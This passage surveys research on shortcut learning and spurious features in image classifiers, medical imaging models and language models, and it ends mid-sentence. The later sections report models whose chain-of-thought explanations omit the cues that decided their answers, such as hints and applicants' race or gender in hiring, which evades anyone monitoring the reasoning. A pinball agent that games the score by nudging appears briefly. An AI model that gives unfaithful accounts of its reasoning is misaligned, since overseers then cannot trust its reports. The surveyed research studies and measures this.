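Most of these experiments used small networks or image classifiers. Language models start with extensive earlier training, which affects which features are available to them. In 2026, researchers tested what happens when two features of a text predict the label equally well. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two categories. In one case, every passage in the first category was code with Spanish text, and every passage in the second was English prose, so the model could learn to use either the language or the presence of code. They then tested it on Spanish prose and on code with English text, and it sorted them by language.

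The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including capital letters, emotional tone, medical topics and lying, which made 663 usable pairs. For each pair, they measured how strongly the model favoured one feature over the other on the held-out combinations, in log-odds. They then gave each feature a single strength score, so that

expected margin = strength of feature 1 − strength of feature 2.

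Each feature gets a score, like a chess rating. Scores calculated from the other pairs predicted the winner of a new pair 92.4% of the time. Language and "leetspeak" (spelling with numbers in place of letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest, which is a concern for anyone training a classifier to detect them.

The researchers also trained probes on the original model's internal state, and for these the scores have a simple explanation. Suppose that Spanish moves the average state by a vector a, English moves it by −a, and code and prose move it by b and −b. A simple probe trained on Spanish code and English prose measures how far a state lies in the direction a + b. For Spanish prose it gives

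(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²,

which is positive if language moves the state more than code does. The probe therefore follows whichever feature has the larger effect on the state. This resembles Hermann and Lampinen's finding that training favours what is already easy to read.

The size of a feature's effect on the average state predicted its strength much less well for fine-tuning than for probes, and the two methods' rankings of features agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.63). Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it, but hardly affected the probes. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave nearly every passage the same label. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. Underspecification therefore seems to matter most when features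 are closely matched, while availability seems to determine which feature the model uses when one is clearly stronger.

The experiments were exploratory, and the researchers expected at least one of their conclusions to be wrong. But the ranking was similar in four other language models from different families and of different sizes, which makes the general pattern more credible.

### Recovering an ignored core feature

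Suppose that a hospital has model B and wants it to use the lesion sign. If the network still encodes the sign, retraining only the output layer may be enough. This method, also called deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Freeze all the network's layers except the last.
2. Collect a set of images in which each combination of label and spurious feature is equally common, such as sick and healthy patients with and without the tag.
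3. Retrain the last layer on these images.

The tag no longer predicts the label in the new data, so giving it weight as a sign of disease doesn't help the last layer classify those images. The method takes little compute, and Le and colleagues note that it has improved accuracy on minority groups in earlier work. That improvement is evidence that networks often learn core features but barely use them.

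Le and colleagues tested it on photographs of skin lesions. In the training data, 47% of benign images contained a coloured calibration patch, and no malignant images did. For the test, the researchers inserted patches into malignant images. The network's accuracy on each group was:

| Network | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 99% | 57% | 37% |
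| Last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 75% | 51% |
| Patch neurons removed, last layer retrained | 81% | 99% | 77% | 56% |

Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 37% to 51%, but it did not make the network ignore the patch. The accuracy gap between malignant images with and without a patch grew from 20 to 24 percentage points. Much of the improvement seems to have come from the network answering "malignant" more often, which also explains why accuracy on benign images without patches fell. Higher accuracy on the worst group therefore does not prove that a network relies less on a feature.

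The table's last row relates to how the method works. Le and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that last-layer retraining acts much like pruning, because it removes the influence of many neurons that carry the spurious feature. They tested direct pruning by using heatmaps to find neurons that responded mainly to the patch and setting those neurons' output weights to zero. Pruning alone raised accuracy on the worst group only from 37% to 40%, while pruning combined with retraining gave 56%.

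If retraining works mainly by pruning, it should work best when separate neurons carry the core and spurious features. Le and colleagues found some neurons that focused on the patch and others that focused on the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image, so removing one of those also removes information about the lesion. Neurons that carried only the spurious feature were harder to find in vision transformers, another common type of image network. The heatmap evidence is limited, since a neuron's map may highlight a patch just because the patch stands out.

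No change to the last layer can recover a feature that the earlier layers have lost. In *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, Zhang and Bottou (2023) argue that a single training run does little to preserve features that don't improve performance on the training task. In their demonstration, weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, raised a network's accuracy on a ten-category image task from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they froze the network and trained a new last layer for a different task with 100 categories, accuracy was 29.2% with weight decay and 49.7% without it, because weight decay had discarded features that would have been useful for the new task.

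But separate runs can keep different features. Zhang and Bottou trained ten copies of a network on the same images with different seeds, joined their internal states, and trained one new last layer on the result. On the original task, accuracy rose from 75.6% for one network to 78.4%. On a new task, identifying plant and animal species, it rose from 37.9% to 49.7%. A single, much wider network with more weights than the ten copies combined reached only 38.7% on the new task. For a hospital, this suggests training several networks and then one new last layer on their joined states, in case only some of the networks have kept the lesion sign.

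### The cost of removing a spurious feature

The hospital could instead remove the tag from the data and train again. This guarantees that the new model can't use the printed tag, but it may lower accuracy. Accuracy may drop because the core features are too noisy to predict the label on their own, or because removing the tag damages them, as when a box painted over the tag also covers part of a lung.

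Khani and Liang show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), and explain in a Stanford AI Lab post, that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when neither reason applies. This happens because the training data do not cover every way inputs can vary, so the model has to fill the gaps, and a spurious feature changes how it fills them.

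The paper's example has three core features and an outcome y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃. The spurious feature, s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, is computed from the core features, so it adds no information. The only training example has z = (1, 0, 0), y = 2 and s = 1. Many linear models fit it perfectly, and training produces the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does when the weights start at zero.

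Without s, that model puts a weight of 2 on z₁, for a sum of squares of 4. With s, it can put a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, for a sum of only 2. It therefore uses s, although z₁ alone would be enough. Replacing s with its formula shows what each model assumes about the core features:

| | Weight on z₁ | Weight on z₂ | Weight on z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relationship | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model with s | 2 | 2 | −2 |
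| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The model with s happens to be right about z₂ but is badly wrong about z₃, while the model without s is moderately wrong about both. Removing s therefore helps some groups and harms others. For test cases with z = (1, 1, 0) and z = (1, 0, 1), the true outcome is 4. Removing s changes the prediction from 4 to 2 in the first case, which makes it worse, and from 0 to 2 in the second, which makes it better.

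The overall effect of removing s depends on the test population. If z₂ and z₃ vary independently around zero with variances v₂ and v₃, the average squared error is 16v₃ with s and 4v₂ + 4v₃ without it, so removing s increases the error whenever v₂ is more than three times v₃.

Khani and Liang found a similar trade-off in photographs of celebrities. They trained a small network to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick, and told it whether the person was wearing earrings. The network was 82% accurate. Giving it the wrong earring information lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points, so it relied heavily on that information. But removing the information and retraining lowered accuracy by only 1 point. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for people who wore only one of them.

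Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang prove that this happens in their linear setting with two spurious features. A hospital that paints over the tag should therefore test whether the new model relies more on the scanner's contrast. They also show that additional unlabelled data can be used to keep the original model's predictions without its reliance on the spurious feature. In the X-ray example, this data could be scans from other hospitals that no radiologist has yet diagnosed.

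## Reliance found in classifiers trained on real data

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers planted the feature or chose it in advance. With ordinary data, they first have to suspect a feature, then show that the model relies on it, and measure how much the model's accuracy depends on it. Few published cases include all three steps.

### A watermark on horse photographs

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs used to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches from each area of the image and weights the results. The other was a deep neural network first trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in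 1,000 categories. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse photographs above others, was 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network.

The researchers became suspicious because heatmaps for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner of some horse photographs. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark at the bottom, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade. When the researchers removed the watermark from individual photographs, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. Adding the watermark to a picture of a sports car made the Fisher vector classifier label it a horse. The Fisher vector classifier is therefore a real counterpart to model B, and the network to model A.

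The edits are much better evidence than the heatmaps, because Clark and colleagues found that such maps highlight watermarks whether or not a network has learned to use them as a shortcut. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that a different type of model, which learned to treat horses as anomalies, also picked up the watermark, but bases this on heatmaps.

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not report how far accuracy would fall without the watermarks. The fall would probably be limited, because about four-fifths of the horse photographs had no watermark. When the researchers grouped the heatmaps by similarity, they found four patterns. Two centred on the watermark, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. A third centred on a horse with its rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

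A model that passes a test for one spurious feature can still rely on another, as the same grouping method showed for the deep network. The network takes only square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and changing how the images were padded strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories.

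### Pneumonia and the hospital that took the X-ray

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of X-rays labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

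The scores within each hospital are more informative than the drop. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score was higher because it also compares patients across hospitals, and any model that can recognise the hospital can easily rank a sick patient at Mount Sinai above a healthy one at the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gave an AUROC of 0.861. Much of the pooled score of 0.931 may therefore not reflect skill at reading X-rays.

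Nobody can edit an X-ray so that it comes from another hospital and is otherwise the same. Zech and colleagues instead varied the strength of the correlation in the training data. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
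|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks did better at familiar hospitals when the hospital was a better predictor of the label. This is good evidence that training teaches networks to use the hospital as a cue, because the five sets differed in little else. The harm in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

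Removing the cue would be difficult. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of an image could also be used to identify the hospital. In NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

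Training at a single hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they inspected the images manually.

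### COVID-19 detectors and laterality markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many took all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. On images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance.

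A drop in performance at a new hospital can have other causes. For example, X-rays in publications may show unusually clear signs of disease, while some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues tested this explanation by counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler models.

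Their heatmaps often highlighted laterality markers, which label the patient's left or right side. The markers looked different in the two collections. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by about 280.

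They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size to check that the networks weren't just reacting to the editing. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker had, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tended to be in positive images, also multiplied the odds by about 700. These edits show that the networks relied on the marker and the shoulder position, although each figure describes only one or two images.

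A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For example, differences in how patients were positioned were similar in the American and Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of disease. That is plausible, but they did not measure the share. Half of the performance disappeared on the Spanish data, and some of the other half may also have come from shortcuts.

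### Colour patches in skin images

The evidence in the skin-cancer case is more complete, because researchers edited hundreds of images and measured the change in accuracy. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied the coloured calibration patches that Le and colleagues later used in their retraining experiments. The patches appeared in 46% of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Earlier researchers had noticed the patches, so Nauta, Walsh and colleagues measured how much a standard network relied on them.

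Nauta and colleagues tested this in both directions. They used a second network to replace patches in benign images with realistic skin, and they pasted patches into 361 malignant images, leaving out those where the patch would cover the lesion. They also trained another classifier on images whose patches they had replaced with skin. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test images | Original classifier | Classifier trained without patches |
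|---|---|---|
| Benign, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch removed | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch inserted | 19.1% | 51.2% |

Adding a patch beside a cancer made the original classifier miss most of the cancers it had detected without one. Filling the same area with artificial skin had little effect, so the patch itself caused the misses. An ordinary test set would not have revealed the danger, because it contained no malignant images with patches.

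The classifier trained without patches could not have learned that they indicate a benign lesion, yet inserting a patch into malignant images caused it to miss about a third of them. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it reacted unpredictably to an unfamiliar object. Removing a feature from the training data prevents a model from learning that feature's link to the label, but doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore the feature when it appears.

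The study also shows why comparing groups of images can overstate reliance. The original classifier was right on 99.9% of benign images with patches but 53.7% of those without, a gap of 46.2 percentage points. Removing the patches lowered accuracy by only 21.1 points. The other 25.1 points probably arose because the images with patches happened to show lesions that were easier to recognise as benign.

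### Measurements across ImageNet models

Individual cases show that models rely on spurious features in practice and what harm this can cause. They do not show how common the problem is, because researchers choose cases where they expect to find a shortcut and are more likely to publish the ones where they find one. Applying the same test to many models and categories would give a better estimate.

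Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, did this for 89 ImageNet models in four steps:

1. Take a network whose neurons are relatively easy to interpret, and find the five neurons that contribute most to each of the 1,000 categories.
2. Ask people to look at the images and heatmaps for each neuron and judge whether it responds to the object itself or to something spurious, such as the water around an otter. They labelled 630 of the 5,000 pairs of neuron and category as spurious, across 357 categories.
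3. Rank the images in each of these categories by how strongly they activate its spurious neurons.
4. Compare each model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked test images in each category.

All 89 models did worse when the spurious cues were missing, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average. The drop varied about three times as much across categories as across models, and categories with a large drop for one model tended to have a large drop for others (an average correlation of 0.69). Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data matter much more than the design of the model. This is plausible, but all the models were tested on the same 20 images per category, so a few unusually difficult photographs would have increased the drop for every model.

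For 15.7% of the categories, models were instead less accurate when the spurious cue was prominent. On pictures of car wheels, where the cue is the body of a car, accuracy was 54.2 percentage points lower. ImageNet also has categories for cars, and many of the car wheel pictures show a whole car. A spurious feature can therefore lower accuracy by leading the model to predict another category, and sometimes the supposed error is due to a poor label.

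The ranking compares different photographs, so like the groups of skin images, it can't separate the effect of the cue from other differences. An otter on land may also be further away or partly hidden. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by editing each photograph. They added random noise to either the object or the background and calculated

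relative foreground sensitivity = (a_b − a_f) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_b is accuracy with a noisy background, a_f is accuracy with a noisy object, and ā is the average of the two. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that noise on the object does more harm. If accuracy is 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, for example, the score is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33.

Models were more sensitive to the object on average, but for ships and birds they were often more sensitive to the background. The lowest scores came from ResNets (a type of neural network) after adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors. Wang and colleagues also found that adversarially trained models did worse without spurious cues than expected from their overall accuracy.

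CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, did unusually well in Wang and colleagues' test without spurious cues, but Moayeri and colleagues found it relatively sensitive to background noise. These results may not conflict, because the tests measure different things. A noisy background can lower a model's accuracy even if the model doesn't use the background as evidence for a category. The studies also adapted CLIP to the task in different ways.

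Both approaches require a person to recognise a feature or outline an object. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for features that mean nothing to people. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and repeatedly removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's classification until only 5% were left. The networks classified these scattered pixels, which few people would have thought to test, as accurately as the full images and slightly more confidently.

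The selected pixels were also specific to each network. One network correctly classified 94.8% of the images reduced to the pixels it needed most, but a copy trained from a different random start correctly classified only 25.8% of them. The first network's accuracy shows that these pixels are sufficient for its answer, but not that it depends on them when it sees the full image. The selection procedure also used the whole photograph, so the positions of the chosen pixels may themselves reveal the category.

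### Race in chest X-rays

Race is a harder case than a watermark because nobody knows which parts of an X-ray reveal it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* showed that neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. Body mass index did not explain the result. By itself it predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, while networks given the images scored between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients with similar body mass index.

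Networks trained only to detect disease also encode race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that probes could predict age, race and sex from the last internal layer of models for several chest conditions, and that models for eye and skin images also encoded demographic information. A disease model might use race as a shortcut, because diagnoses in the training data differ between racial groups for many reasons, including unequal access to care.

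A successful probe doesn't show that a model relies on race, because the model may encode race without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, compare the probe to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. This comparison is too favorable to the probe, because a probe on the last layer can miss a feature that the model uses.

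Glocker and colleagues looked at errors instead. They trained networks on two public datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which together contain more than 300,000 X-rays. They studied the outputs "no finding" (the X-ray looks normal) and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). For each output, they set a single threshold that gave a 20% false positive rate across all patients. A false positive for "no finding" is a missed disease, and this error was more common among Black patients.

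The groups also differed in other ways. In CheXpert, for example, Black patients were 5 to 8 years younger on average and less likely to have an effusion. The researchers therefore resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and rates of disease. The false positive rates were:

| Output and dataset | White patients, original | Black patients, original | White patients, resampled | Black patients, resampled |
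|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 21% | 16% | 21% | 18% |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22% | 15% | 22% | 16% |

Resampling removed most or all of the gap for "no finding" but much less of the gap for effusion. Resampling did not change the model, so the gap for "no finding" came mainly from the mix of patients in the test set. Training on one dataset and testing on the other left the gaps about the same, which also suggests that they came from the test set.

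Equal error rates do not prove that a model ignores race, since it could use race in ways whose effects on the error rates cancel out. The remaining effusion gap does not prove reliance either, because the resampling controlled only for race, age and the rate of disease, and effusions might have been more severe in one group. Glocker and colleagues also trained networks to predict race and sex alongside disease. This widened the effusion gap from 7 to 12 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR but changed it little on CheXpert. The MIMIC-CXR result is weak evidence, from a single comparison, that the encoding of race affects the effusion output there.

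Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, turned that comparison into a systematic test, which has three steps:

1. Add a second output that predicts the attribute, such as age or race, and train the network on both tasks. Rewarding accurate predictions of the attribute makes the network encode it more strongly, and penalising them makes it encode the attribute more weakly.
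2. Repeat this for 25 strengths of reward or penalty and five random seeds, which gives 125 models.
3. Measure how strongly each model encodes the attribute and how unequal its error rates are, and check whether the two rise and fall together.

They first tried the method on age and pleural effusion, controlling the correlation between the two by dropping some training images. When patients with effusions were 11.2 years older on average than those without, models that encoded age more strongly were less fair (a rank correlation of 0.67). When the ages matched, there was no significant relationship. In the original data, where the age difference was about 3 years, the relationship was weak but significant (0.22).

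This experiment also gives direct evidence that how well a model encodes a feature doesn't determine how much it relies on that feature. A probe for age would have given nearly the same result for models trained on the balanced data and models trained on the biased data that encoded age about equally well. Yet performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the first group and 47% in the second.

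Brown and colleagues then tested race in CheXpert models for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, with a correlation of 0.47, so the researchers concluded that race was acting as a shortcut. Some of the models were fairer than the original and just as accurate. This is consistent with the results for "no finding", because the same training data can produce a shortcut for one diagnosis and not for another.

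Brown and colleagues also studied a skin model that detected acne much less reliably in older patients. The model encoded age strongly, and acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, but the researchers found no significant link between encoding and fairness. This is weak evidence against a shortcut. The correlation was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that they counted as a shortcut for effusion, though only the effusion correlation was significant by the usual threshold.

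The method compares 125 models without examining any one in detail, so it tests a way of training. It also defines a shortcut by its effect on fairness, so it would miss a model that used race without making its error rates less equal. Penalising models for encoding race may also remove other information correlated with race. A flip test would avoid these problems, but it would require two X-rays that differ only in the patient's race, and nobody knows how to make such a pair.

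Correcting a racial shortcut at one hospital may not help at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that corrections during training could close fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the corrected models were often no longer the fairest at new hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there. Glocker and colleagues' resampling suggests one reason, since the size of a gap depends partly on which patients are in the test set. A hospital that buys a model described as fair should therefore measure error rates on its own patients.

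### Models that ignore an input they need

A model can also fail by ignoring the evidence its users think it relies on. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many of the NIH X-rays labelled with this condition show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network could learn to detect the drain and ignore the lung. In an emergency department, it would then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

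Lapuschkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. The network ignored the flippers. It moved the ball to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so the ball kept passing over the switch. Ignoring the flippers did no harm in that version of the game, but the strategy would fail if an update penalised excessive nudging, as real pinball machines do.

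The risk is especially clear for multimodal models, which receive an image with text. For example, a model might receive an X-ray and the question "Which lobe of the lung contains the pneumonia?" The wording reveals that the patient has pneumonia, and if most such questions in the test have the same answer, the model can do well without the X-ray.

The first check is to run the test without the images. Zech and colleagues' ranking by hospital is a baseline of this kind. A high score without images shows that the test is a poor measure of how well a model reads them, but not that the model ignores images when it has them. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 60 without, the images changed at least 10 answers. They could have changed many more, because an image can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

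Removing the image also creates an unusual input, which may make some models refuse to answer. A better test is to replace each image with one from another patient and count how many answers change, which is a flip test for the whole image. A stricter test is to ask the same question about two images that require different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so it can't get both right, however well it guesses from the wording.

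## Whether language models can report the cues they rely on

When a language model works as a classifier, a user can ask it to explain its decision, whereas an X-ray classifier outputs only a diagnosis. For example, a user can ask a model why it answered "yes" or "no" to an interview after reading a résumé. The explanation is further evidence about which cues the model relies on. A tester can check it by changing a cue that the explanation mentions or leaves out and seeing whether the decision changes.

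### Checking an explanation

Suppose that a tester adds "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question. Running the model with and without the hint is a flip test, and it shows whether the answer depends on the hint. Reading the explanation shows whether the model reports this. There are four possible results:

| | The explanation gives the hint as a reason | The explanation does not mention the hint |
|---|---|---|
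| Removing the hint changes the answer | Accurate report | Unreported reliance |
| Removing the hint does not change the answer | Probably a false report | Probably accurate silence |

The bottom row is less certain because the model may have used the hint even if it would have answered B without it. Removing the hint then wouldn't change the answer. Testers can avoid this by hinting at answers that the model does not otherwise give.

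Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can also change between two identical runs. Suppose a model answers B on 10% of runs without the hint and on 50% of runs with it. If the hint never pushes the model away from B, about four-fifths of the B answers given with the hint are due to it. The rest would have occurred anyway, so leaving the hint out of their explanations does not omit a cause of the answer.

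A model's mentions of a hint are evidence that it relied on the hint only if they are more common when the hint changed the answer than when it did not, so the rate among hint-driven answers is not enough by itself. Suppose a hint changes the answer to 40 of 100 questions, and the model mentions it in 12 of those 40 explanations and in 18 of the other 60. The rate is 30% in both groups, so a mention is no evidence that the hint changed the answer. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights a watermark in every network cannot show which networks rely on it.

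A tester also has to decide what counts as reporting a cue. A model that writes "The hint says B, but C fits the passage better" mentions the hint without claiming to rely on it. Omitting a cue is different from denying its influence, since no explanation can list everything that affected an answer.

An explanation can change a language model's decision only if the model writes it before answering. Many models write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can change the answer because the model's later words depend on it.

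### Hints and misleading explanations

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's chain of thought can systematically rationalise a biased or incorrect answer. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and two findings from 2022 about inputs that models barely use. Models often did just as well when their instructions were irrelevant or misleading. Giving random labels to the worked examples in a prompt also hardly reduced accuracy, so an explanation that credited those labels would be false.

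In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the hint test to models that write a chain of thought before answering. According to Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), who build on this test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the paper's main finding was that models failed to mention hints that had determined their answers.

A hint is an artificial cue, so a model that doesn't report relying on one may do little harm. The same failure matters more when the cue is an applicant's race or gender.

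### Names on job applications

Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them equivalent résumés under different names. Karvonen and Marks applied this method to language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took 111 real résumés from information technology, gave each one names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias.

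With a simple prompt, the instructions worked, and interview rates hardly differed between groups. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The company descriptions contained phrases about diversity, but removing these from Meta's description left gaps of similar size.

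Other tests have found smaller effects. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues (2025) that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of 1–2%. The size of the effect depends on the prompt, so a model that passes a name-swap test with one prompt may still rely on the name with another.

The difference in interview rates can also understate how much a model relies on the name. Suppose that out of 100 résumés, nine get an interview only with a Black applicant's name and three only with a white applicant's name. The gap is 6 percentage points, but the name determined 12 decisions. If each group had six résumés, the gap would be zero and the name would still determine 12 decisions.

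Meta's company description produced racial gaps of 6–9 points when GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer only "yes" or "no". The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For this last test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) A model that reasons before answering is in effect a different classifier from the same model answering directly, so a tester has to check the version the employer will use.

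### Silence about race and gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender in the conditions where interview rates differed, using keywords and a GPT-4o review. Neither method found any.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason. In one scenario, its interview rates were 10–11 percentage points higher for Black and female applicants. For 63 résumés, changing the implied race or gender reversed the decision, and the model's reasoning never acknowledged this. If these cases are a fair sample, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the true rate of acknowledgement.

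The flip test shows that the cue mattered in the same cases where the reasoning didn't mention it, which makes this a clear example of unreported reliance. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed it.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that the accuracy of stated reasoning depends on the task. A model may need to work through a difficult mathematics problem in writing, so the text has to contain much of the real calculation. Screening a résumé doesn't require written steps, and one can find plausible reasons for either decision in almost any résumé. The instructions against bias may also have discouraged the models from mentioning race or gender.

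### Removing race and gender from the internal state

A name can suggest age or social class as well as race or gender, so Karvonen and Marks tested whether the gaps came from the models' internal representations of race and gender by neutralising those representations. This requires access to a model's internal state, so they could do it only with four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

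For each attribute, they ran the model on artificial decision scenarios, some about hiring and others about matters such as credit, and calculated its average internal state for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1. Let b be the midpoint between the groups' average positions along u. The intervention replaces each internal state v with

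v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If one group's average position is 3 and the other's is 1, every applicant moves to 2. The rest of the state stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did this at every layer and for every word.

Concept erasure, as in amnesic probing, would instead move everyone to 0, which in this example is far from both groups. Such unnatural states may be why simple erasure severely damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials, while moving to the midpoint did not.

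The intervention reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in settings where the model had shown no bias. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores fell by less than half a point for Mistral Small and Gemma-2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the Gemma-3 models.

Karvonen and Marks also tested résumés without names, adding a line about an alumni group at either a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or a mostly white one (Georgetown University or Emory University). The line produced gaps too, and neutralising the same directions mostly removed them. The directions came from separate scenarios that did not involve these colleges, so this result is good evidence that the models used the college as a sign of race. But the directions may also carry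 information that tends to accompany race, such as class.

The evidence about reasoning and the evidence about internal states come from different models. The explanations that did not mention the cue came from commercial models, whose internal states the researchers could not edit. Studying both in one model would show whether its explanations also omit the cue represented by the internal direction that drives its decisions.

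### Reporting learned weights

Models can describe some of their own decision rules accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) trained language models to make choices by giving each attribute of an option a particular weight, then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. As with planted watermarks, the researchers could compare the answers with a known rule.

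A simple version shows how such a comparison can work. Suppose a model chooses between flats A and B, which have values aₖ and bₖ for attribute k. An analyst can estimate the model's weights wₖ from many choices by fitting

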